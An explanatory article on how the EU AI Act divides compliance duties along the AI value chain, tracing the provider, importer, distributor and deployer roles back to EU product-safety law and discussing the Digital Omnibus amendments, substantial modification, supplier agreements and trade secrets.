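# How the EU AI Act divides responsibility along the AI value chain, and what it takes from product law

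## How does EU product law divide duties among manufacturers, importers and distributors?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. An AI product often passes through a series of companies, called the AI value chain. For example, one company trains a model, another builds it into a tool for sorting job applications, a reseller markets the tool, and an employer uses it. The Act determines which of these companies must test the product, document it and answer to the authorities. Its drafters took most of this scheme from the EU's product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and electrical appliances. The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026.

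Product-safety law places most duties on the manufacturer. Importers and distributors have lighter duties to carry out checks, but either takes on the manufacturer's duties if it rebrands a product or alters it in certain ways. The AI Act puts a "provider" in the manufacturer's place and adds duties for the "deployer", the professional user.

### The 2008 framework and its template

The product rules rest on the New Legislative Framework (NLF), a package of two laws that the EU adopted in July 2008. One of them, Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, governs accreditation, the public control of the bodies that test and certify products. It originally also covered market surveillance, the checks that authorities make on goods already on sale. The EU moved market surveillance into a separate Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, which has applied since July 2021 (Ashton, *European product act*,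 a 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament).

The division of duties comes from the other half of the package, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). The Decision is a set of model articles that legislators copy into laws on particular products, and it places no duties on companies directly. Some articles have blanks for legislators to fill in, such as how long a manufacturer must keep its documents. A kettle maker's duties therefore come from the Low Voltage Directive, which reproduces the model articles for electrical equipment. The Parliament and Council conceded that they could not legally force later legislators to use the template, but they called it "a clear political commitment" and asked for any departure to be justified. They also accepted that sectors with comprehensive systems of their own, such as food, medicines and cosmetics, might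 need other solutions. Elsewhere the template has spread widely. One Council of the EU document lists six regulations with harmonised duties for companies, on subjects from cableways to batteries.

Under EU product law, the manufacturer is whoever makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A supermarket that commissions an own-brand kettle from a factory is therefore the kettle's manufacturer in law. An importer is a person or company based in the EU that places a product from outside the EU on the market. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available on the market. "Making available on the market" means any supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. "Placing on the market" is the first such supply in the EU, and most duties attach to that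 moment.

### What each company must do

Laws on the NLF model normally set only "essential requirements", which describe the result a product must achieve but not how to engineer it. The manufacturer must design and make the product to meet these requirements and draw up technical documentation. Before the product is sold, the manufacturer must also carry out a conformity assessment, or have someone else do so, to show that the product meets the legal requirements. The Decision gives legislators a range of assessment procedures to choose from, called modules, which run from the least to the most stringent. For low-risk goods, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself. Riskier goods require the involvement of a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a member state has notified to the Commission as competent.

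Harmonised standards make the assessment easier. These are technical specifications that the European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. If a manufacturer follows one, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may instead prove conformity another way, but this takes more work. The presumption applies only if the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Since December 2018, the Commission has published these references through formal implementing decisions, according to its document *The new legislative framework and the eco-management audit scheme*.

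Once the product passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. By affixing the marking, the manufacturer states that the product meets all applicable requirements and takes full responsibility for that, though shoppers often mistake the marking for official approval. The manufacturer must also put its name, its address and an identifying number on the product, keep later production runs in conformity, and keep its documents (for ten years under the Low Voltage Directive). If it later has reason to believe that a product does not conform, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and if there is a risk, it must also inform the national authorities.

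Before placing a product on the market, the importer must make sure that the manufacturer carried out the right assessment procedure, drew up the technical documentation, affixed the marking and supplied the required papers. The importer does not repeat the assessment. It must also add its own name and address, look after storage and transport, test samples where the risk warrants it, keep a copy of the declaration, and be able to produce the technical documentation when an authority requests it. The same article bars importers from placing non-compliant products on the market, so an importer that places a dangerous kettle on the market breaks the rule even if all its papers are in order.

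Distributors must act with "due care". A distributor has to verify what it can see: the marking, the accompanying documents, instructions in a language its customers understand, and the names of the manufacturer and importer. It does not have to ask for the technical documentation. If goods are faulty, under the rules' wording an importer must take corrective measures itself, while a distributor must make sure that somebody takes them.

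Article R7 of the template requires each company to tell the authorities, on request, which business supplied it with a product and which businesses it supplied. An inspector who finds a faulty kettle in a shop can then trace it back to its source, and from there to the other shops that stock it. The duty does not cover sales to consumers.

### Why the duties fall where they do

One reason for the split is that the manufacturer has detailed knowledge of the product's design and production. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that this makes it best placed to carry out the whole assessment, which should therefore remain its obligation alone. A wholesaler cannot redo an insulation test on a design it has never seen, and requiring every trader in the chain to try would multiply costs without making the product safer.

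A French inspector has little power over a factory outside the EU, so the law also needs someone closer to hold responsible. Importers therefore have more duties than distributors because they brought the product into the EU, although neither designed it. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which builds on the same idea, many types of goods can be sold lawfully in the EU only if a company based there is responsible for the paperwork. This can be the manufacturer, the importer, an authorised representative (an agent with the manufacturer's written mandate) or, if there is none of these, the warehouse firm that stores and ships the goods.

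Both considerations presuppose that one company knows the finished product thoroughly and that the product stays as that company made it.

### Rebranding and alteration

Under Article R6, an importer or distributor counts as the manufacturer, with all the manufacturer's duties, if it places a product on the market under its own name or trademark. The same applies if it alters a product already placed on the market in a way that "may" affect whether the product meets the legal requirements.

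For example, a South Korean company designs an electric kettle and sells it under its own brand. A Dutch wholesaler brings it into the EU and sells it to a French chain of shops, which resells it unchanged. The Korean company does the electrical tests, compiles the technical documentation and affixes the CE marking. The wholesaler confirms that this has been done and adds its own address. The chain checks for the marking, the French instructions and the Korean company's and wholesaler's addresses, and keeps the boxes dry.

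If the chain sells the same kettle under its own brand, it becomes the manufacturer, even though the kettle is unchanged. It then needs technical documentation, a completed assessment and a declaration in its own name. This holds even though "placing" a product on the market means supplying it for the first time, which the wholesaler had already done. Article R6 expressly names distributors, who by definition come in after the first supply, so the rule would have little effect on them if it covered only first supplies. The result also fits the purpose of the scheme, because buyers and inspectors see only the chain's name on the kettle and will turn to the chain when the kettle fails.

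In a last variant, the chain keeps the Korean brand but fits a stronger heating element so that the water boils faster. The kettle now draws more current and runs hotter, so the original tests no longer apply to it. The chain is again the manufacturer, because the change *may* affect compliance, whereas a new cardboard box would not. Nobody has to show that the altered kettle is dangerous or breaks a rule.

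Article R6 has two gaps that become important for AI. It gives the new manufacturer no right to the original manufacturer's technical documentation, so the French chain would have to negotiate for the Korean test reports or commission its own. It also covers only importers and distributors, so it would not apply to a café that buys the kettle and rewires it for its own kitchen. Some newer laws are broader. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 can treat any person who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, and the AI Act's rule on changes of role also covers users.

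Most disputes are likely to concern what counts as a modification. Under the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, replacing a worn part with an equivalent one is maintenance. If an overhaul changes a product's original performance, purpose or type and significantly affects its compliance, the law treats the result as a new product, and whoever did the work takes on the manufacturer's duties. Similarly, a software update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, it also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the updated product. For a kettle with a wireless connection, a patch that stops the app from crashing is maintenance, but an update that lets the owner switch on an empty kettle from another city probably is not, unless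 the manufacturer considered that use from the start. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification also depends on what was foreseen in the original assessment.

### Liability for damage is a separate matter

Authorities enforce all these regulatory duties whether or not anyone has been harmed, but the duties do not entitle an injured person to compensation. Compensation comes from product liability law, for which the EU has a new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853. It replaces a 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product, and also against the maker of a defective component if the component went into the product within the manufacturer's control and made it defective. The component maker is not liable if the fault lay in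 the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, is liable as a manufacturer unless the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. Component makers are therefore more exposed here than under the NLF template, whose duties fall on those who market the finished product. For example, a firm that supplies heating elements to the kettle factory might have to pay damages to a customer, even though it had no duty to draw up a declaration of conformity for the kettle.

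### The planned European Product Act

The Commission is revising the framework. Its 2026 work programme grouped the reviews of the NLF, the Market Surveillance Regulation and the law on standards under the name "European Product Act", with adoption due in the third quarter of that year. A paper before the Council of the EU favoured a single Act for the NLF and market surveillance, with a separate law on standards.

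Online shopping is the main pressure behind the reform. Ashton reports that 1.4 billion low-value consignments entered the EU in 2022 and 4.6 billion in 2024, and informal figures give 5.8 billion for 2025. When a consumer orders a kettle directly from a seller in China, there may be no importer as the Decision defines one, and no one within the authorities' reach who has checked the paperwork. Hosting the sale does not in itself give the marketplace an importer's duties, because the Decision's list of "economic operators" contains only manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. In spring 2025 authorities examined toys and small electronic devices on sale at four major marketplaces and found 55% of them non-compliant. They had chosen goods with a particular risk of non-compliance, so the figure cannot be generalised to all imports.

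The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, concluded in April 2026 that the problems lie in enforcement rather than the rules. The inspection figures in Ashton's briefing lend this some support. Authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, and a duty that is so rarely checked will do little to influence sellers, whoever bears it. But more inspectors would not help much where no company in the EU is responsible for the product, and the case for new rules seems stronger there.

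Euronews first reported on a draft of the Act in September 2026, in *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). *Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026) reports that the draft would make a company based in the EU legally responsible for every non-compliant import. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, that company would be an importer or an authorised representative. Marketplaces would have to verify that each product carries a digital product passport, an electronic record of its identity and compliance, or another record that identifies the manufacturer. After a warning about an illegal product, they would have to remove it and keep it from reappearing. A marketplace that failed to do so could in some circumstances become responsible for the product. Importers would also pay a fee towards inspections.

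Online marketplaces can currently choose whether to take on the importer's obligations under the EU's customs reform. In their *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act*, the European consumer organisation BEUC and its co-signatories asked for the marketplace to be the responsible operator whenever no other company in the EU is liable or traceable.

The revision may also reach Article R6. The Commission's 2022 evaluation of the NLF found that the framework focuses on when a product first enters the market, which makes it a poor fit for goods that people later repair or recycle. The European Parliament has called for common definitions of refurbishers, remanufacturers and repairers, so that they are not wrongly treated as manufacturers. It also wants a harmonised definition of "substantial modification" and a standard procedure for deciding when a change qualifies.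 An environmental coalition quoted by Ashton would go further and let a used product keep the presumption of conformity it had when new, so that any check would cover only the refurbishment. That would help repair shops, but it would mean relying on an assessment that may be many years old.

The Commission missed its third-quarter target. *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) gave 6 October as the new release date, but whether the Commission met it is unconfirmed. The law firm Maak Law reports that a proposal on standards has already followed. A proposal changes nobody's duties until Parliament and the Council adopt it, and the 2008 template remains the model.

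### The categories of the AI Act

The AI Act applies these requirements for documentation, conformity assessment and CE marking mainly to high-risk AI systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways.

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. For example, when an AI system serves as a safety component of a lift, both the AI Act and the older product law apply.

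A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. This applies even if no physical product is involved. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, documentation and sales material. A provider can avoid the classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

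The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Under the agreement that Parliament and the Council of the EU reached on 7 May 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems within regulated products.

General-purpose AI models are a separate category. They can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into many different systems. A model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds an interface and the other components that let people use it, as when a developer turns a language model into a chatbot. The high-risk category covers systems, not models, and model makers have their own set of duties. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model, the tool is a high-risk system and the software company is its provider. The firm that trained the model is the provider of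 a general-purpose model, and it may know far more than the software company about how the tool's central component behaves.

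## Who is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and when does the role pass to someone else?

The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as a company that sells recruitment software, has most of the duties that product law gives a manufacturer. Importers and distributors have the same names and most of the same tasks as in the EU's 2008 template for product legislation.

| Role in product law | Role in the AI Act | Main duties for a high-risk system |
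|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Provider (Article 16) | Meets the requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy; runs a quality management system; keeps the documentation; carries out the conformity assessment; affixes the CE marking; corrects faults |
| Importer | Importer (Article 23) | Checks that the provider did the assessment and the paperwork; adds its own name and address; holds back systems it has reason to think non-compliant |
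| Distributor | Distributor (Article 24) | Checks the marking, the declaration, the instructions, and the provider's and importer's details; holds back systems it has reason to think non-compliant |
| None | Deployer (Article 26) | Follows the instructions; has competent people oversee the system; monitors it; keeps its logs; reports risks and incidents |

The provider's duties in Article 16 go somewhat further than a manufacturer's. For example, every provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, whereas the 2008 template requires one only under some of its assessment modules. Many providers must also register their systems in an EU database.

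The deployer has no close counterpart in the product-law template, which places no compliance duties on the user of a product. Employers do have duties towards staff who work with machines, but those come from workplace safety law. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*, deployers must keep logs for at least six months, manage the data they feed into the system, and tell workers and their representatives when they use it in the workplace. Deployers who use the system to help make decisions about people must also inform those people. According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, a deployer must stop using the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. One reason for these duties is that the people at risk often did not buy the system. A rejected job applicant, for example, did not choose the hiring tool and cannot see how the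 employer uses it.

### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25(1) extends the rule on rebranding and alteration that Article R6 established for products. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 25* applies the rule to "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party". Such a company takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that rebuilds a hiring tool for its own use can therefore become the provider, although Article R6 would not apply to a business that alters a product for its own use.

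A company becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. The wording does not require the company to change the software or resell it. Unlike Article R6, this rule is "without prejudice" to contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so a vendor and a customer can agree that the vendor will keep the duties after a rebranding. This exception for contracts does not apply when a company becomes the provider by modifying a system or changing its purpose.

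Article 3(23) defines a **substantial modification** as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that was assessed. This is narrower than Article R6, which does not mention what the manufacturer planned and applies even if an alteration only "may" affect compliance.

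Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The system must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, according to Schnurr (2026) in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

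Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A vendor that includes yearly retraining in its assessment does more work before the sale, but its customers may be able to retrain the tool without becoming providers. If the vendor assesses only one fixed version, it saves that work but leaves more risk with any customer that retrains the tool. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment even when the original provider makes it, but under the Blue Guide's approach, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

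The European Commission has promised to explain when an update stops being routine. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the Commission's planned guidelines for 2026, including separate ones on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) expected the value-chain guidelines in the second or third quarter of the year. The Commission appears not to have published either document by early December.

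Schnurr suggests two models for the missing guidance. EU guidance on medical devices gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes, and a flowchart for telling them apart. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, a company asks whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. The same method would work for AI with different thresholds, since the existing ones concern only cybersecurity.

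A company can also become the provider by changing an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, even if the software stays the same. Article R6 has no such rule, since it applies only when a company puts its own name on a product or alters it. The AI Act needs one because Annex III classifies systems by use. A program that sorts documents may be harmless in a marketing department but high-risk in a recruitment office.

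Giving a new purpose to a system that was already high-risk counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr thinks a change from one use listed in Annex III to another can be presumed substantial. He finds the law less clear when a company widens a system's purpose within a single listed use.

### The first provider's release

Article R6 adds a manufacturer but contains no provision releasing the original one. Under Article 25(2), by contrast, the initial provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" as soon as one of the three events occurs. If one of a vendor's 200 customers rebrands or modifies its system, the vendor stops being the provider of that system but remains the provider of the other 199. The vendor normally still has to give the new provider information and access.

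Releasing the vendor from the provider's duties makes sense when a customer has rebuilt the system, since the vendor can hardly vouch for changes it did not make. It is harder to justify when the customer has only rebranded the system, because all those duties then move from the company that knows the system best to the customer.

A contract can prevent this, but the drafting is awkward. Article 25(1)(a) allows an agreement that leaves the duties with the vendor, while Article 25(2) releases the vendor whenever the circumstances in Article 25(1) occur. The most sensible reading is that the role never passes under such an agreement. Alternatively, the contract may only settle who does the work and who pays, and the authorities can still pursue the company whose name is on the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026)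 repeat the proviso about contracts in a footnote without resolving the point.

The initial provider may not know that it has been released from the role. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company to notify the initial provider when modifying a system.

### Product manufacturers and the Digital Omnibus

Under Article 25(3), the manufacturer of a regulated product can be the provider of a high-risk AI system that is a safety component of that product. Suppose a lift manufacturer buys an AI system that detects people caught in the doors. The manufacturer is the system's provider if it sells the system with the lift under its own name, or if it puts the system into service under its own name after the lift has gone on sale. This is close to ordinary product law, in which the manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including the parts it bought.

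The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reduced the number of companies in this position. According to its recitals, the old definition of "safety component" risked making too many systems high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only add convenience, assist users or improve performance don't have a safety function.

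A system can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that optimises a factory's energy consumption may fall outside the definition if its failure would only waste energy, unlike one that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

The Omnibus also moved machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk regime to the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI by 2 August 2028. Article 25(3) no longer applies to machine manufacturers because it covers only products listed in Section A of Annex I, and machinery is now in Section B.

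The Omnibus postponed the rules for other high-risk systems, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and by a year to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission had proposed tying the dates to the availability of harmonised standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Companies may therefore have to comply before the standards are complete. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

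AI systems already on the market before a cut-off date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

### A hiring tool in four situations

Suppose that in 2028 a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, so the vendor had to assess the tool before selling it.

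**If the retailer uses the tool as sold**, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is a deployer. The retailer assigns trained staff to oversee the rankings, keeps the logs, informs applicants, and reports to the vendor if something goes wrong.

If the retailer puts its own name on the tool, it becomes the provider, unless its contract with the vendor allocates the duties differently. It must then have a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it did not write. The Act does not specify how close the name must be to the system, so a company logo on the web page around the tool might not count.

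A company that puts its own name on an AI system takes on fewer duties when the use is not high-risk. *EU AI Act unpacked 22*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes an employer that gives a general-purpose chatbot its internal policies and offers it to staff as an "AI Assistant" under the company's name. The employer could become the provider of that assistant, but answering questions about company policy is not in itself a high-risk use, so the duties in Article 16 would not apply.

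If the retailer retrains the tool, whether it becomes the provider depends on what it changes and what the vendor planned for. Schnurr describes a human resources department that starts using a hiring tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. A retailer that made these changes would probably have made a substantial modification and become the provider if the vendor's assessment covered none of them.

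His milder variants are harder to classify. The department might retrain the tool each year on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some demographic groups. It might adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, or use the tool for every job in the company. In any of these cases, the retailer remains a deployer if the vendor's assessment covered the change; otherwise it risks becoming the provider. A settings page is at least some evidence that the vendor expected customers to adjust the weights. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model, it remains the provider but may need a new assessment.

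**The retailer uses a general-purpose chatbot instead.** It connects the chatbot to a batch of CVs, supplies a job description and a standard prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist. In a similar case, Schnurr concludes that the company became the provider because it changed the chatbot's purpose, which made a system that was not high-risk into one that was. DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of a multi-purpose tool, rather than its maker, determines the intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties.

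The Commission's draft classification guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, complicate this answer. They start from what the chatbot's maker tells customers in its instructions, contracts, terms of service and marketing. If the maker presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the maker's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. The maker must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

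This changes who the provider is, because the rule on changed purpose applies only to systems that are not already high-risk. If the maker sells the chatbot without effective limits, the chatbot is high-risk from the start and its maker is the provider. A retailer that uses it to rank applicants, without rebranding or substantially modifying it, is then only a deployer. But if the maker has excluded recruitment throughout its materials, the retailer changes the chatbot's purpose by ranking applicants with it, and so becomes the provider. DLA Piper's reasoning fits this second case much better than the first.

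The draft therefore gives makers of general-purpose systems a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses, which would shift the provider's duties to their customers. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version.

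Everyday office use is even less clear. Recruiters may rank applicants themselves but ask a restricted chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for becoming a provider would turn many ordinary users into providers. The Act's exemption for preparatory tasks may cover a plain summary, but probably not a comparison that scores individual applicants, since that may amount to profiling.

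### The objection that AI is never finished

The chatbot case illustrates a broader objection to the Act's design. Product law assumes that one manufacturer controls a product until it is finished and then sells it, but companies update and repurpose AI systems long after the sale. The law professor Lilian Edwards made this argument in *Regulating AI in Europe*, a 2022 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for treating AI like a manufactured product rather than a system that many parties deliver and change over time. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit raise a related doubt about whether product safety tools can adequately protect fundamental rights.

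The Act's defenders can reply that its duties continue after the sale. Article 25 transfers the provider's role to another company if that company makes a substantial change to the system. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and deployers must monitor the system and report problems. If a retailer notices that its hiring tool has begun to rank older applicants lower, it must tell the vendor, which must investigate and correct any breach.

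This reply works well when one identifiable company deliberately changes an already assessed system, but it is weaker when the risk comes from several systems together. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and others use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan covered by the original assessment, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the ward system's vendor validated its alarms against the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well.

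Nobody in this example has made a substantial modification, and no duties pass to anyone else under Article 25. Monitoring might reveal the problem, since Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but each vendor mainly sees its own system. The hospital is best placed to see the whole chain, but it has only a deployer's duties.

Small updates create a similar difficulty, because a provider can make many changes that are each too minor to count but together produce a very different system. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, consider periodic reassessments of the combined effect of these changes, though he acknowledges that they would add to providers' costs. Without such a check, the comparison with the original assessment would be much less useful for a system that changes every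 few weeks.

The objection is strongest for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A retailer might buy an agent for general office work and ask it to fill a vacancy, and the agent might score the applicants without being told to. Under the Commission's draft, the agent's maker would be the provider unless it had effectively excluded recruitment. If the maker had effectively excluded it, the question would be whether the retailer "modified the intended purpose" by giving an ordinary instruction. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases because it presupposes that a company chose the high-risk use.

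## What must earlier suppliers give the company that carries the duties?

A retailer that becomes the provider of a general-purpose chatbot by using it to rank job applicants must assess the system's risks, document the data behind it and show that it is accurate enough. But another company built the chatbot, and perhaps a third trained the model inside it. A shop that puts its own brand on a kettle can at least have a laboratory test it. The retailer can test how the chatbot ranks a sample of CVs, but that won't show what data went into the model or which faults the model's maker has already found.

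In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call the limit on how far a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) treats information sharing as the main way to extend that horizon. Suppliers face the same limit. A model maker may not know that a retailer two contracts away is using its model to choose shop staff.

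Article 25 contains two duties meant to help. Under Article 25(2), an initial provider must assist the company that takes over its role. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must set out the suppliers' help in a written agreement. Neither duty applies before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus amended both:

| | 2024 text | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the initial provider | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access, other assistance | The same, expressly including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing |
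| Effect of a disclaimer | No duty to hand over documentation | No duty to cooperate or to hand over documentation |
| Inputs that require a written agreement | AI systems, tools, services, components, processes | The same, plus AI models |
| EU-level fines for breach | None listed | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### What the initial provider must hand over

The 2024 version of Article 25(2) barely specified what help the initial provider had to give. The amended text adds specific requirements, each of which applies only "where relevant". The technical documentation must be sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties in Article 16. The initial provider must also disclose the limitations and failure modes it knows of, and give the new provider targeted access to the system, including for testing and validation.

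These additions work best when the system was high-risk from the start. If a retailer rebrands a hiring tool, the vendor already has the documentation because its own conformity assessment required it. The maker of an ordinary document sorter had no obligation to prepare such documentation. If a customer starts using the sorter on job applications, the maker must make sufficient documentation "available", but it is unclear whether it must write new documents or only share existing ones.

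The list began in the European Parliament, whose committees proposed a broader version in March 2026 that would have placed the same duty on makers of general-purpose models used in high-risk systems. The final law dropped these makers from Article 25(2), which covers only the company that first released the *system*, and added "AI model" to Article 25(4) instead. Model makers must therefore agree terms with the provider, but they do not owe it the three listed items. The Omnibus's recitals do not explain the choice.

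### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies an input that a high-risk system uses or integrates, from a language model to a data-labelling service. The supplier and the system's provider must make an agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art".

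Adding "AI model" probably changed little in substance, though a model maker can no longer argue that the duty doesn't cover models. The 2024 text already excluded general-purpose models from its open-source exception, which would have been pointless if the duty had not covered models, and Schnurr had read "components" as including them.

DLA Piper considers the changes to Article 25 among the least noticed but most important in the Omnibus. The firm expects contracts to cover documentation, testing, logging, model updates, audit rights and support after incidents. In its example, an integrator builds a customised claims tool for an insurer on top of another company's model. The insurer needs to settle in advance who can explain the model, who controls updates and who will support the conformity assessment.

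On Schnurr's reading, suppliers have to provide only information that the provider needs to meet a specific obligation under the Act. At a minimum, they must give whatever the provider needs for compliance and cannot reasonably find out for itself. The two sides can decide how to cooperate but cannot waive the duty altogether.

Suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement. A programmer who publishes code for extracting text from CVs under such a licence, for example, needs no agreement with the retailer. This **open-source exception** does not cover general-purpose models, and it is hard to see how a company that publishes such a model for anyone to download could comply. The company may never hear from the model's users, so their only written agreement may be the licence, which is unlikely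 to promise help with conformity assessment.

The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements. In June 2026, Schnurr's *Rules for High Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* still described them as terms the Office could produce, and it is unconfirmed whether the Office has issued any since. The provision on model terms still lists only tools, services, components and processes, because the legislators did not add AI models there.

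### The disclaimer

An initial provider can avoid the duty to help under Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This wording fits a chatbot or a document sorter, but not a hiring tool, which is already high-risk. A hiring-tool vendor therefore probably cannot use such a disclaimer to refuse help to a customer that rebrands or modifies the tool.

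For general-purpose chatbots, the disclaimer may remove almost all of the maker's duty to help. Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, the retailer becomes the provider by changing the chatbot's purpose only if the maker has consistently excluded high-risk uses. A maker that has done so has almost certainly also made the statement that releases it from Article 25(2). If the Commission adopts the draft unchanged, the maker will usually owe the retailer no help when the retailer takes on all the provider's duties in this way. The duty would still matter for narrower products, such as a sorter sold for marketing documents, if the maker never mentioned recruitment.

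The exception's wording also creates a problem, because in the European Commission's consolidated text it begins "This paragraph shall not apply". The paragraph both releases the initial provider from the provider's role and requires it to cooperate, so read literally, the exception lets a disclaimer cancel both rules. A chatbot maker that forbade use in recruitment would then remain a provider of the system after the retailer had turned it into a hiring tool, while a maker that set no such limit would be released.

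That result would be perverse, and the end of the sentence is evidence against it. It says that a disclaimer removes the obligation to cooperate and hand over documents, and it doesn't mention the provider's role. A court would probably conclude that the release still applies. But the literal reading has some support. The Omnibus split the paragraph into subparagraphs and refers elsewhere to "the second subparagraph", which contains the duty to cooperate. The legislators could have limited the exception to that subparagraph, but they kept the old opening words.

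A disclaimer may also fail to protect the maker from Article 25(4), which has no equivalent exception. The Act does not settle this. The retailer could argue that the chatbot maker supplies "an AI system" used in a high-risk system and must therefore sign an agreement. The maker could reply that Article 25(2) deals specifically with repurposed systems, and that its disclaimer would achieve nothing if Article 25(4) imposed the same duty anyway.

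### Trade secrets

Article 25(5) preserves intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3, on product manufacturers, contains no duty to share anything, while paragraph 4 does. The reference to paragraph 3 may be a numbering mistake, though the Omnibus left it in place.

The omission is weak evidence that a supplier cannot plead secrecy under Article 25(4). Recital 88, which is not binding but guides interpretation, describes the suppliers' duty as one that should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. The supplier can also negotiate confidentiality terms, since the parties write the agreement themselves. They still need to reconcile secrecy with the supplier's duty to enable the provider to comply "fully".

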